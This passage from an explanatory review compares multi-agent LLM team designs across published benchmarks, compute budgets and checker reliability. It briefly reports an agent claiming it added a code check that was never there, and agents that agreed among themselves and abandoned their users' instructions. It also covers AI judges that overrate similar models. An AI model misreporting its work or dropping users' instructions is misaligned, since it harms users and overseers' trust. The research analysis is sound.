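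### What a shared notebook adds

Agents can also coordinate by writing down what they find. *Analyzing Information Sharing and Coordination in Multi-Agent Planning* (Ou, Vaduguru and Fried, 2025) is the source of the often-repeated figures that a shared notebook reduced errors by 18% and an orchestrator reduced them by a further 13.5%. The agents planned trips of three to seven days in TravelPlanner, a test with a database of about four million entries, including flights, hotels and restaurants. Separate agents researched transport, hotels, restaurants and attractions, and another wrote the itinerary. A plan passed only if it met every constraint, such as the budget.

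| System | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Single agent | 1.25% | 7.5% |
| Team in a fixed order, no notebook | 1.25% | not reported |
| Team in a fixed order, with notebook | 5% | 15% |
| Team with notebook and orchestrator | 6.25% | 25% |

The 18% refers to invented details, such as hotels that aren't in the database. Ou and colleagues don't show the calculation, but they report that 17.5% of plans contained at least one invented name before they added the notebook. The 13.5% is the largest of four changes. With the orchestrator, plans broke 11.0% of hotel constraints instead of 24.5%, a drop of 13.5 percentage points. Results for transport improved by about five points, while results for restaurants got slightly worse.

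Meiklejohn concludes that the notebook matters more than the orchestrator. The GPT-4o results fit that conclusion, but the difference may be only two trips. The pass rates are all multiples of 1.25%, which suggests a test of 80 trips. If so, the notebook helped the team pass three more trips and the orchestrator one more. With Claude Sonnet 4, the orchestrator raised the pass rate by ten percentage points, probably because, unlike a fixed order, it could send the team back to change the flights or the hotel when a later choice broke the budget.

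The researching agents' search results went into the notebook automatically, but only the planning stage at the end could read it. The researching agents therefore couldn't use it to coordinate, although Meiklejohn describes it as a way to do so. Its main effect was that the last agent didn't have to rely on the other agents' summaries. Still, the fixed-order team had no managing agent, and on Claude Sonnet 4 it produced twice as many passing trip plans as the single agent.

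Later systems have done much better on the same test. *ATLAS*, a team that tracks constraints and criticises its own plans, reached 44.4%. Bui, Li and Liu (2026) reached 52.65% with a small 8-billion-parameter model. Their coordinator divides the budget and other resources between the days of the trip, agents plan the days in parallel, and a program enforces the budget and prevents repeated choices. An agent can also reject an unworkable share of the budget. Because this design combines a manager with fixed rules, its result doesn't support either side on its own.

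### When a record is enough

Meiklejohn suggests that the CALM theorem, a result from computer science, explains when agents can rely on a shared record. Under the theorem, a program running on several computers can reach a consistent result without coordination exactly when it is monotonic, meaning that new information never forces it to withdraw an earlier conclusion.

Collecting a list of security flaws is monotonic, since finding one flaw doesn't remove another. Setting the price in the product launch isn't, because the pricing agent has to withdraw its assumption about the reporting feature. A note about the change in a shared record helps only if the pricing agent reads it before fixing the price, and the agent would have to know by then that no such note was still to come. The theorem is about ordinary programs, and it guarantees only that every computer ends up with the same result,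 not that the result is true.

In one of Anthropic's August experiments, 45 agents searched for security flaws, sharing findings through a forum and reviewing each other's work. They found 266 flaws, while agents that searched assigned areas on their own found 21. But the forum group used about four times as many tokens, and roughly half of its findings were outside the areas assigned to the other agents. Within those areas, the two groups found about the same number of flaws per token. The forum group also had an arbiter, an agent that decided whether each reported flaw was real and new.

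### A compiler written without an orchestrator

The best-known success for a team without a managing agent is a C compiler written by 16 agents running on Claude Opus 4.6, which Carlini described in February 2026 in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. The agents worked for two weeks over nearly 2,000 sessions, which cost just under $20,000. The compiler has about 100,000 lines of code and can build the Linux operating system for three processor families. It passes 99% of the tests in most of the compiler test collections Carlini tried.

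Each agent had its own copy of the program. It claimed a task by adding a text file with the task's name to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software made the second choose another. An agent then did the work, merged in the others' changes, sent back its own and deleted the text file. The agents had no messaging system and usually picked the next obvious problem. Some had special roles, such as removing duplicated code or criticising the design.

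Cursor's peer team had failed with a lock on a single shared file, which left agents waiting for each other. Carlini's agents locked only the task they were working on. Carlini put most of the effort into tests that showed the agents what to do next. Agents will solve whatever problem the tests define, so an imperfect test leads them to solve the wrong one. When new features kept breaking old ones late in the project, Carlini added an automatic check that prevented this.

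The arrangement stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel. Earlier, each agent could take a different failing test, but compiling the kernel was one large task. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this by having GCC, an established compiler, build most of the kernel's files while the new compiler built the rest, chosen at random. The agents then found different bugs. This worked only because a correct compiler already existed to compare against, and few projects have an equivalent.

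The finished compiler still relies on GCC for one part of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, the code it produces runs more slowly than GCC's even with GCC's optimisations turned off, and fixes often broke something else. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler system LLVM, reviewed the compiler's code and was generally impressed. Carlini didn't try the same job with an orchestrator or with one agent, so the project shows that a team can do this without a manager, but not that a manager would have made the work slower or worse.

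### When two coding agents did worse than one

In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found much worse results for peers on a benchmark of 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries. In each task, two agents add different features to the same program. The features are compatible but usually affect overlapping code. Each agent works on a separate copy and can message the other at any time. Software merges the two versions at the end, and the result has to pass the tests for both features.

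Pairs of agents on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded at building two features about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent that built both. In a smaller test on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some of that drop may be because more features had to work.

Messages took up as much as a fifth of the agents' steps. They reduced conflicts between edits but didn't raise the success rate. When an agent sent a plan in its first message, 29.4% of the merges had conflicts, compared with 51.5% otherwise. In one run, two agents carefully agreed who would edit which lines but never discussed the values their code should use, and the program failed even though their edits merged without conflicts.

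Khatua and colleagues also read 50 failed runs. In 42% of them, an agent was told its partner's plan but worked as if the partner's code wouldn't exist. In another 32%, an agent didn't do what it had said it would. One agent said it would add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had, but the check was missing from the merged program. Its partner had no way to find out, because it couldn't see the first agent's copy of the code.

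The compiler agents merged each other's changes throughout the project and ran tests on the combined program, while the CooperBench agents never saw the merged result or the tests it had to pass. CooperBench's tasks also contained conflicts by design, and its models were older. The contrast suggests that peers coordinate better through a shared program they can test than through promises. CooperBench didn't test a team with an orchestrator, so its results support using a single agent more than adding a manager.

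Newer models may avoid conflicts partly by avoiding each other's work. Anthropic had teams of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building text-adventure games. Two older models opened 876 and 980 pull requests and merged almost none of them. Most of the newer ones merged more but rarely touched another agent's files. Appointing one agent as chief executive didn't produce a good game either, but according to the commentary on the experiments, this agent had the title but no power to cancel work or control the budget.

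### Are tests a supervisor?

A supporter of supervision could reply that the successful teams were supervised, even though no agent managed them. In the compiler project, the task files prevented duplicate work and the tests rejected bad changes. Carlini calls the project a new approach to supervising language models. He also supervised it himself, watching for mistakes, writing tests to catch them and finding a way to divide the work on the kernel. In MAKER, people supplied the strategy and the steps, and a program counted the votes and threw out suspect answers.

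Teams that organise themselves may also give one member a similar job. In *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (2026), one team's procedure makes an agent the "Minority Evidence Adjudicator". This agent must assess every claim that departs from the emerging consensus before the team may settle on an answer.

Rules outside the team also protect users' instructions, which the agents can otherwise bargain away. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three agents each had orders to convert the same project to a different programming language. In several runs, agents on Mythos 5 ended the conflict by agreeing to write all three versions, measure their speed and keep the fastest. Two of the agents then abandoned what their users had asked for. Anthropic had set up the conflict on purpose, but goodwill between the agents could not have satisfied all three users.

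The objection doesn't show that the supervisor has to be an agent. Code is enough when someone can write down the requirement in advance. For the product launch, a short program could reject any contract that promises delivery before the product is scheduled to be ready. It could also catch the wrong price, but only if someone had thought to make the pricing agent list the features it assumed.

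## Comparing the arrangements at equal compute

Carlini's compiler and Cursor's browser show that teams can finish large jobs with or without a managing agent, but neither project was a controlled comparison. To learn what an arrangement contributes, researchers have to run the same models on the same tasks and change only who talks to whom and who decides, but in practice other things nearly always change too.

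### What else changes when a team replaces one agent

Suppose a single agent answers questions from memory, while an orchestrator can send a worker to search the web. If the team scores higher, the search may explain the whole difference. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov rely on a theorem by Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi about this problem. When two systems differ in their tools, retrieved documents or transcript length, nobody can tell from the scores whether a gain came from better coordination or from extra information.

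A team usually makes more calls to the model than a single agent does, so it may do better only because of the extra computation. "Equal compute" can mean the same number of calls, tokens or steps, or the same cost or time. Three agents that each take ten steps in parallel finish as quickly as one agent that takes ten, but they do three times the work.

Even a careful comparison can leave differences between teams besides the one being tested. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) compares two kinds of team with identical workers, tools and data. In the flat team a manager may only comment, while in the hierarchical team it can order a worker to redo a step. But the manager with authority also reads the whole shared record after every step, not just the latest output, and its team may take up to 15 steps instead of nine. If the hierarchical team did better, the reason could be the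 authority, the extra reading or the extra steps.

The results also depend on the baseline. A fair comparison for five agents that vote is with one model that answers five times and takes the most common answer, a method known as self-consistency. In one set of comparisons that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-analysed, teams won 42% of the time against a single answer but only 25% of the time against self-consistency. The second figure is somewhat unfair to the teams, because the baseline was the best score on record for self-consistency. In a separate comparison at similar compute, the team methods debate and mixture-of-agents beat self-consistency by 1.3 and 2.7 percentage points respectively.

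Theory doesn't settle which use of a fixed budget is best. An agent that thinks for longer eventually stops improving, at an error rate that Anchan and Sen write as $\varepsilon_\infty$. If the budget pays for many separate attempts and a vote instead, only the errors that the attempts share remain. When each attempt has error rate ε and a share ρ of that error is common to all of them, voting wins at large budgets if

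$$\rho\,\varepsilon < \varepsilon_\infty$$

For example, if each attempt is wrong 20% of the time and half of those errors are shared across attempts, voting can reduce the error rate to about 10%. That is better than an agent whose error rate levels off at 15%, but worse than one that reaches 5%.

Running two arrangements on different software frameworks can also distort a comparison between them, because the frameworks themselves can use different amounts of compute. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (Orogat, Rostam and Mansour, 2026) reports a test in which the same model planned the same trip in two popular agent frameworks. LangGraph, where the developer fixes the order of steps, needed four model calls and 183 tokens. CrewAI, where agents delegate to each other by role, needed seven calls and 3,140 tokens.

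### 260 configurations

Kim and colleagues ran the largest attempt at a controlled comparison. They posted the first version in December 2025 and later expanded the study to 260 configurations, each a combination of a model, a benchmark and one of the five arrangements. The nine models came from three families: GPT-5 and its mini and nano versions, Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5. All the arrangements used the same tools and task prompts. The standard teams had three workers.

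| Arrangement | Mean success | Turns per task | Success per 1,000 tokens, as published |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| Single agent | 0.466 | 7.2 | 67.7 |
| Independent team | 0.370 | 11.4 | 42.4 |
| Peer team | 0.477 | 26.1 | 23.9 |
| Centralised team | 0.463 | 27.7 | 21.5 |
| Hybrid team | 0.452 | 44.3 | 13.6 |

All the arrangements except the independent team have mean scores within 2.5 percentage points of each other. An orchestrator made almost no difference on average, and peers without one did slightly better. These means seem to leave out the two benchmarks that Kim and colleagues added later. The single agent averages 0.466 on the original four but 0.455 on all six. On all six, the peer team averages about 0.46 and the centralised team about 0.44.

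The averages hide large differences between kinds of work. The next table gives the single agent's success rate and how much each team raised or lowered it in relative terms.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent | Peer | Centralised |
| :- | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| Finance Agent: questions for a junior analyst | 34.9% | +57% | +74.5% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus: research across websites | 31.8% | −35% | +9.2% | +0.2% |
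| Workbench: office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9% | −11% | +5.6% | −1.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairs to real software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −5.4% | −3.1% |
| Terminal-Bench: command-line jobs | 34.4% | +1.7% | −6.5% | −19.2% |
| PlanCraft: making items in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −41.5% | −50.3% |

On finance, success rose from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%. On PlanCraft, the centralised team's success fell to 28.2% and the independent team's to 17.0%.

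The results for SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench are much less certain than the others because each model attempted only 20 tasks per benchmark. The 95% confidence interval for a single model typically extends about 20 percentage points either way. GPT-5, for instance, solved 30% of the Terminal-Bench tasks alone (95% interval 10% to 50%) and 45% in a centralised team (25% to 65%).

Every benchmark also scores one final result, such as an answer, a repaired program or a finished item. None requires a schedule, a contract and a price that agree with each other, so the study tests an orchestrator's general usefulness more than its ability to reconcile documents.

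### Why finance and crafting came out so differently

A question about a company's prospects is easy to divide among agents. In Kim and colleagues' finance example, one worker looked at regulation and news, another at the company's official filings and a third at the effect on its operations, and the orchestrator combined what they found. The single agent had to run its searches one after another and didn't search broadly enough.

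In PlanCraft each move changes what is possible next. A single agent took three turns to look up the recipe for a diorite wall, move the diorite to the crafting grid and craft the wall. The centralised team assigned one worker to look up the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. Looking up the recipe takes one quick call and every agent can see the inventory, so only the third worker had anything useful to do. The team also used compute on messages that the task didn't need.

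The finance result is strong evidence for dividing that kind of work, but weaker evidence for supervising it. Independent teams, whose outputs a program joined together, reached about 55%, so they achieved roughly 20 of the centralised team's 28 percentage points of improvement without any coordination. On a benchmark of 50 questions, the centralised team scored about eight points higher than the independent team and only two points higher than the peers.

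### Were the budgets really equal?

Kim and colleagues state that they gave every system the same total budget, which averaged 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial. Other details in the paper don't fit this. The appendix lists a maximum of 10 iterations for a single agent, 27 for the peer team (three agents, three rounds and three iterations each) and 45 for the workers in a centralised team. Kim and colleagues also report that the teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as the single agent.

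The efficiency column in the first table points the same way. It can't be literally correct, since a system that uses thousands of tokens per trial can't succeed 67.7 times per 1,000 tokens. If the ratios between the rows are right, however, they show how many tokens a centralised team used for each token the single agent used:

$$\frac{0.463 / 21.5}{0.466 / 67.7} \approx 3.1$$

The same calculation gives 1.3 for the independent team, 2.9 for the peers and 4.8 for the hybrid team.

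If the teams did have more computation, their poor results become more convincing, because the extra tokens should have helped them. The finance gain becomes weaker evidence for coordination, because a single agent allowed 45 iterations might have read the same filings.

More workers make the budget problem worse. The number of turns grew faster than the number of agents, and Kim and colleagues estimate that a team of ten would need about 157 turns. They conclude that under a fixed budget, each agent has too little left for reasoning once a team exceeds three or four. Their tests of team size are less clear, however, because Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents.

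### The 45 percent threshold

The paper's best-known practical rule is that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. It comes from a regression that predicts success from the model's general ability, the number of tools, the number of agents and several measures of coordination. Kim and colleagues calculate the threshold from two of the three terms that contain the number of agents, leaving out a small one for overlapping work. One is the direct effect of adding agents, with a coefficient of 0.040. The other reduces that effect as the single agent's success *P* rises, with a coefficient of −0.236. The two cancel out when

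$$0.040 - 0.236\,P = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad P \approx 0.17$$

The regression measures *P* in standard deviations from the average, and Kim and colleagues convert 0.17 to a success rate of about 45%.

The direct effect is not significantly different from zero (p = 0.487). The other coefficient is significant at the usual 0.05 threshold before correction (p = 0.004), but not after correcting for testing 19 coefficients at once (p = 0.084) or after allowing for the data coming from only six benchmarks (p = 0.105).

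Kim and colleagues still call this saturation their most robust finding, because one related coefficient passes both tests. That coefficient, for the single agent's success by itself, is positive. This means only that all the systems do better where a single agent does well, which would be true with or without a threshold.

The results for individual models give the rule some support. Kim and colleagues report that it held in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. That count is correct if the single agent is compared with the best of the four teams in each combination, although three of the gains below the threshold were a single extra task out of 20. Centralised teams alone followed the rule more clearly above the threshold than below it. They scored lower than the single agent in all seven combinations where the single agent reached at least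 45%. In the other nine, they scored higher in five, the same in two and lower in two.

Chance would produce part of this pattern anyway, because a single agent will tend to look better or worse than the teams depending on its luck on 20 tasks. The general idea is plausible, since a system that already solves most tasks has less to gain from help. But 45% is too uncertain to use as a cut-off.

### What the error amplification figures measure

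The study also reports that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralised teams, 5.1 for hybrid teams and 7.8 for peers. The first figure cannot mean that an independent team fails 17 times as often as a single agent. The single agent failed on 53.4% of tasks, so even a team that failed every time would have a failure rate only 1.9 times as high.

Kim and colleagues define a second measure that does compare failure rates:

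$$A_{\text{task}} = \frac{\text{share of tasks the team fails}}{\text{share of tasks the single agent fails}}$$

They put this ratio at about 1.1 to 1.3. The mean success rates above give 1.18 for the independent team and 1.01 for the centralised team.

The larger figures are estimates of how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in the agents' records. It is unclear how such estimates apply to an independent team, whose members never exchange messages. Elsewhere in the paper, Kim and colleagues give independent teams a coordination failure rate of zero and report that these teams made only 4.6% more factual errors than a single agent.

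The amplification factor was also a weak predictor of success. Its regression coefficient was close to zero (p = 0.658), although its interaction with the single agent's success was significant. Kim and colleagues used a single value of the factor for each arrangement on every benchmark, so the regression can hardly separate its effect from those of other differences between arrangements.

The independent team is also a weak baseline, because nothing in it compares the agents' outputs or takes a vote. So the gap between 17.2 and 4.4 can't show that an orchestrator limits errors better than a vote or an automatic test would. A later section covers experiments that test the spread of errors more directly by putting deliberately faulty agents into teams.

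### Fewer contradictions and omissions

The study's best evidence for an orchestrator is a breakdown of the errors by type.

| Error | Baseline | Independent | Peer | Centralised |
| :- | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| Logical contradiction | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 11.5% | 9.1% |
| Leaving out earlier information | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 11.2% | 8.3% |
| Accumulated numerical error | 20.9–24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
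| Misunderstanding between agents | none possible | 0% | 3.2% | 1.8% |

Centralised teams had the fewest contradictions and omissions, as supporters of supervision would expect. But peer teams achieved most of the same reduction, so an agent may mainly need someone to read its work, whether or not that reader is in charge. Hybrid teams had a misunderstanding rate of 12.4%, possibly because their workers received messages from both the orchestrator and each other.

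A contradiction here means an agent asserts and denies the same thing, or draws a conclusion that conflicts with its own premises. Two workers who give different delivery dates in separate documents might not count. The centralised team made fewer errors of these kinds than the single agent but completed about as many tasks.

### Strong workers or a strong orchestrator?

If supervision is the hard part, a strong orchestrator with weaker workers should do better than a weak orchestrator with stronger workers. Kim and colleagues tested this on BrowseComp-Plus by pairing a strong and a weak model from the same company.

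| Models | Strong orchestrator, weak workers | Weak orchestrator, strong workers | All strong |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano | 19% | 21% | 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.7 | 37% | 42% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash | 18% | 23% | 37% |

The teams with strong workers did better in all three families, but only by two to five points on 100 tasks. The paper also gives a second figure of 32% for the all-strong Claude team, which would put the mixed team well ahead. At Cursor, however, cheap workers did well under a strong planner. The difference may come from the type of work. In web research, an orchestrator can't recover a fact that its workers overlooked, whereas in programming, a planner makes design decisions that the workers only have to follow.

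### Predictions for newer models

Kim and colleagues report that their regression correctly predicts the best arrangement for 87% of configurations not used to fit it, though these came from the same benchmarks. In cross-validation, the regression explains 37.3% of the variation in success. A much simpler regression with only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36.0%, so the detailed measures of coordination add very little.

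They also tried three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus:

| Model | Single agent | Independent | Peer | Centralised | Hybrid |
| :- | -: | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 35% | 48% | 48% | 39% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36% | 40% | 50% | 44% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34% | 36% | 40% | 48% | 40% |

The regression predicted that the hybrid team would be best with all three models, but it never was. The centralised team beat the single agent with each of them, by 3, 8 and 14 points, though with the older models it had made no difference on this benchmark. So better models don't always make an orchestrator less useful, although the doubts about equal budgets apply here too.

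### Five designs with the same information

In May 2026 Nechepurenko and Shuvalov instead gave every design the same information and let each use as much computation as it needed. Every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and could look up a market's description and price history but could not search the web. The agents estimated the probabilities of 100 events on Polymarket, a site where people bet on what will happen. All the outcomes became known after the model's training data ended.

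They compared five designs:

- In the ensemble, three agents made separate estimates and a program averaged them.
- In the debate, three agents criticised each other's estimates and revised their own.
- The orchestrator gave parts of the question to three specialists and combined their answers.
- In the pipeline, one agent did the research, another analysed it and a third made the forecast.
- In the consensus design, three agents kept revising until their estimates were within five percentage points of each other, for at most three rounds.

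The Brier score measures how far the forecasts were from what happened:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the forecast probability for event *i*, and $y_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

| Design | Brier score | Tokens per event | Cost per event |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
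| Pipeline | 0.153 | 55,253 | $0.36 |
| Ensemble | 0.159 | 15,362 | $0.10 |
| Orchestrator | 0.162 | 49,215 | $0.31 |
| Debate | 0.170 | 36,015 | $0.23 |
| Consensus | 0.181 | 15,113 | $0.10 |
| Market price alone | 0.152 | none | none |

The orchestrator cost three times as much as the ensemble and was no more accurate. Their scores differed by 0.0002 on the 94 events for which every design produced a forecast. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that confirming a difference that small would take more than a million events.

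The other differences aren't firmly established either. None of the ten pairs of designs differed significantly, even before correcting for multiple comparisons. The smallest p-value was 0.075, and the corrected threshold was 0.005. A less strict analysis suggested that the consensus design was worse than the pipeline, the ensemble and the orchestrator. It would take about 500 events to settle whether it is, and between 1,100 and 2,500 to settle most of the other comparisons.

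Nechepurenko and Shuvalov predicted in advance that an orchestrator would improve calibration, meaning that events it rated at 70% would happen about 70% of the time. Instead, its calibration was among the worst, perhaps because of uncertainty about how much weight to give its specialists. They also predicted that pressure to agree would make agents drop correct minority views. The forecasts for one oil-price event, which did happen, fit this prediction. The pipeline gave it a probability of 85%, the ensemble 58% and the orchestrator 55%, but the debate ended at 12% and the consensus design at 15%.

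The study has no single-agent baseline, so it can't show whether using a team helped. The agents could also see the market price, and no design improved on it, which left little room for the benefits of good coordination to show. Forecasting one probability several times is mostly redundant work, so the result is weak evidence about teams whose members do different parts of a job. The paper also reports that no design reached its safety limit of 12,000 tokens per event, but all five designs averaged more than that.

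### Do more agents help?

*Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with six published team designs rebuilt in the same software. All seven systems ran on GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. Each system attempted all 3,302 tasks three times. The tasks came from ten benchmarks covering mathematics, reasoning, reading, programming and following instructions.

| System | Accuracy | Tokens per task |
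| :- | -: | -: |
| EvoAgent | 79.7% | 30,037 |
| Single agent | 76.7% | 23,713 |
| ChatEval | 74.9% | 103,023 |
| LLM-Debate | 74.7% | 32,987 |
| Jarvis | 69.3% | 8,654 |
| CAMEL | 68.6% | 7,725 |
| AutoGen | 67.9% | 11,635 |

EvoAgent, which gradually changes its agents' instructions, beat the single agent in all three runs. The other five teams lost in all three, even though Debate used 1.4 times as many tokens as the single agent and ChatEval used 4.3 times as many.

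The budgets differed, however. Fu and colleagues limited each run of the basic agent to the same number of steps, but a team could start several runs or finish early. Jarvis, CAMEL and AutoGen used between a third and a half of the single agent's tokens, so they may have lost partly because they did less work. A fair test would need to let them continue.

The ranking also depended heavily on the task. Debate raised accuracy from 85.0% to 94.7% on the programming exercises in HumanEval. ChatEval raised it from 63.1% to 85.3% on a test of following instructions, but solved only 4.4% of a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 48.9% for the single agent. Nearly two-thirds of EvoAgent's overall gain came from one collection of reasoning puzzles. EvoAgent used fewer tokens than the single agent on those puzzles, so extra computation doesn't explain that gain.

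Some teams replaced a right answer with a wrong one. In one ChatEval run, Fu and colleagues looked at 371 mathematics problems for which they could read the first agent's initial answer. The team changed 36 correct answers to wrong ones and only six wrong answers to correct ones.

Jarvis is the closest of the six to a centralised team, with a controller that plans the work and passes it to other agents. It did poorly on the ten benchmarks but best on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that require searching, reading files and using tools. It solved 46.7% of them, compared with 37.6% for the single agent, and used about a quarter fewer tokens. That fits the finance result from Kim and colleagues, since research tasks often divide into parts. But when Fu and colleagues repeated the test with the smaller model Qwen3-32B, the single agent solved 30.9% and Jarvis 26.1%, and all the other teams did worse.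 Each GAIA test was run only once.

Fu and colleagues also tried a Claude Code workflow on the same GAIA tasks, again with GPT-4.1. It solved 66.7% of them using about 53,000 tokens per task, compared with 332,000 for Jarvis. Its software and limits were different, so this isn't a fair comparison of arrangements. Still, the 20-point gap is larger than any difference between the six teams and the single agent on GAIA, which suggests that the surrounding software can matter more than who reports to whom.

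### When a good score hides poor teamwork

A team can also succeed without its members working together. In *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown*, Jang and Kim (2026) studied methods that automatically choose agents' roles and the links between them to suit one kind of question, using the small open model gpt-oss-20b. They then tested the resulting teams on other kinds. A team designed for legal questions scored 41.8% on science problems, better than the 38.9% of a team designed for science. But the legal team's agents mostly didn't keep to their roles. In one such transfer, an agent called the Legal Text Extractor tried to do a physics calculation.

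Next, So and colleagues changed one part of the teams at a time. Replacing the links between agents with those from a team designed for another subject changed accuracy by between −5.4 and +2.8 percentage points. Replacing the agents' roles in the same way lowered it by 8.6 to 18.6 points. In these teams, what each agent was told to do mattered more than which agents it could talk to. A centralised team may therefore score highly because its workers are capable and have good instructions, even if the orchestrator contributes little.

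### Comparisons on stronger models

Orogat and colleagues tested one of an orchestrator's jobs, planning before the work starts, by giving models mathematics and common-sense questions with and without CrewAI's planning step. On GPT-4.1, the step reduced accuracy on school mathematics problems from 94.2% to 80.7%. On two versions of GPT-5.6 and on Claude Opus 5, the change in accuracy ranged from +0.2 to −2.9 points across three sets of questions. With planning, GPT-5.6 took 2.5 to 4 times as long, and Opus 5 took 9 to 15 times as long. These questions are short enough for a model to answer directly, so planning could still help on a large project.

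They also compared networks of up to 100 agents that could message only their neighbours. When every agent could message every other, they reliably agreed on a common value. But when 50 agents had to pair up, a fully connected network succeeded 24% of the time and a hierarchy 80%. The hierarchy had 13 rounds and the fully connected network three, because the number of rounds depended on how far messages had to travel, so the 56-point difference can't be attributed to the hierarchy alone.

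Perhaps the most relevant test of strong agents comes from machine-learning engineering, where an agent has to build and improve a predictive model. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) compares a basic coding agent with one that could delegate to subagents, three agents running in parallel, and three parallel agents that could also message each other. The basic agent did not do significantly worse than any of these arrangements. The three parallel agents shared one physical machine, so they could try more ideas but had to compete for its computing power. This makes the comparison fairer on hardware than most, but it doesn't show whether three agents with a machine each would have done better than the basic agent.

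## Can a checker tell a wrong output from a right one?

A supervisor that reads every output adds little if it approves the wrong ones. Suppose a team produces 1,000 outputs, and 100 of them are wrong. A checker catches 80% of the wrong outputs and mistakenly rejects 5% of the good ones. It accepts 20 wrong outputs and 855 good ones, so the share of accepted outputs that are wrong is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.2}{0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.9 \times 0.95} = \frac{0.02}{0.875} \approx 2.3\%$$

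That is far better than 10%, but it assumes that the checker is equally likely to catch every error. A worker may be wrong because its model learned something false, such as an outdated tax rate, and a checker that learned the same thing will approve the result. If half of the worker's errors come from false information that the checker also learned, and the checker catches 80% of the rest, it accepts 60 wrong outputs instead of 20.

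| Who has to approve | Wrong outputs accepted | Good outputs accepted | Accepted outputs that are wrong |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| Nobody | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| One checker, no blind spot | 20 | 855 | 2.3% |
| One checker with the worker's blind spot | 60 | 855 | 6.6% |
| Two checkers with the worker's blind spot | 52 | 812 | 6.0% |
| Two independent checkers, no blind spot | 4 | 812 | 0.5% |

A second checker with the same blind spot as the first helps little, because it can't detect 50 of the 60 errors the first one missed.

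Blind spots also make a checker's rejections less reliable. The checker without one rejects 80 wrong outputs and 45 good ones, so 36% of its rejections are mistakes. The checker with the blind spot rejects 40 wrong outputs and the same 45 good ones, which raises that share to 53%. A worker that acts on a mistaken rejection may change a correct answer to a wrong one, as agents in debates often did.

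### Two approvals or one

Sah and Stiglitz (1986), two economists, compared ways of screening projects in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every reviewer approves it. In what they called a polyarchy, one approval is enough, so a project that one reviewer rejects gets another chance with the next. With two independent reviewers like the checker above, the rules compare as follows:

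| Rule | Wrong outputs that pass | Good outputs lost |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Both reviewers must approve | 4% | 9.75% |
| A single reviewer decides | 20% | 5% |
| Either reviewer can approve | 36% | 0.25% |

The best rule depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. For the 1,000 outputs above, requiring both approvals stops 16 more errors than a single reviewer would, but rejects about 43 more good outputs. Leaving aside the work of the extra review, requiring both is better if releasing an error does more than about 2.7 times as much harm as losing a good output. Below that ratio, it is better to let either reviewer approve. The ratio is probably above 2.7 for a contract and below it for a list of marketing campaign ideas. In an agent team, a rejected output usually goes back for another attempt, so rejecting a good one may require only some extra computation.

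These figures depend on the reviewers making mistakes independently. If two reviewers always made the same ones, both rules would let through 20% of the wrong outputs, and adding a second reviewer would achieve nothing.

### Different models, similar mistakes

Language models fall somewhere between those extremes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025, a different group from the one that compared the five arrangements) examined multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, an average pair chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses among the wrong answers. Across 349 models on another leaderboard, whose questions mostly had more options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

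Models from the same company or with the same basic design overlapped more, but some apparently unrelated models also gave nearly identical answers. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong.

More accurate models also had more errors in common. This may be because strong models fail mainly on questions that have a tempting wrong answer or an incorrect answer key. In the second case, two models that agree may both be right. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend in 130 models, using a measure that adjusts for accuracy. The models' answers were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty probably isn't the main cause.

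AI judges tend to be more generous to models that make mistakes similar to their own. In one test by Goel and colleagues, judges had to decide whether written answers were correct without seeing the solutions. A judge running on the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 marked 71% of the 7-billion-parameter version's answers as correct, although the smaller model had got only 41% right when the same questions were multiple choice. The judge marked 67% of a Llama model's answers as correct, compared with that model's multiple-choice score of 51%. Across nine judges, the link between similarity and higher marks remained after the researchers allowed for the models' accuracy.

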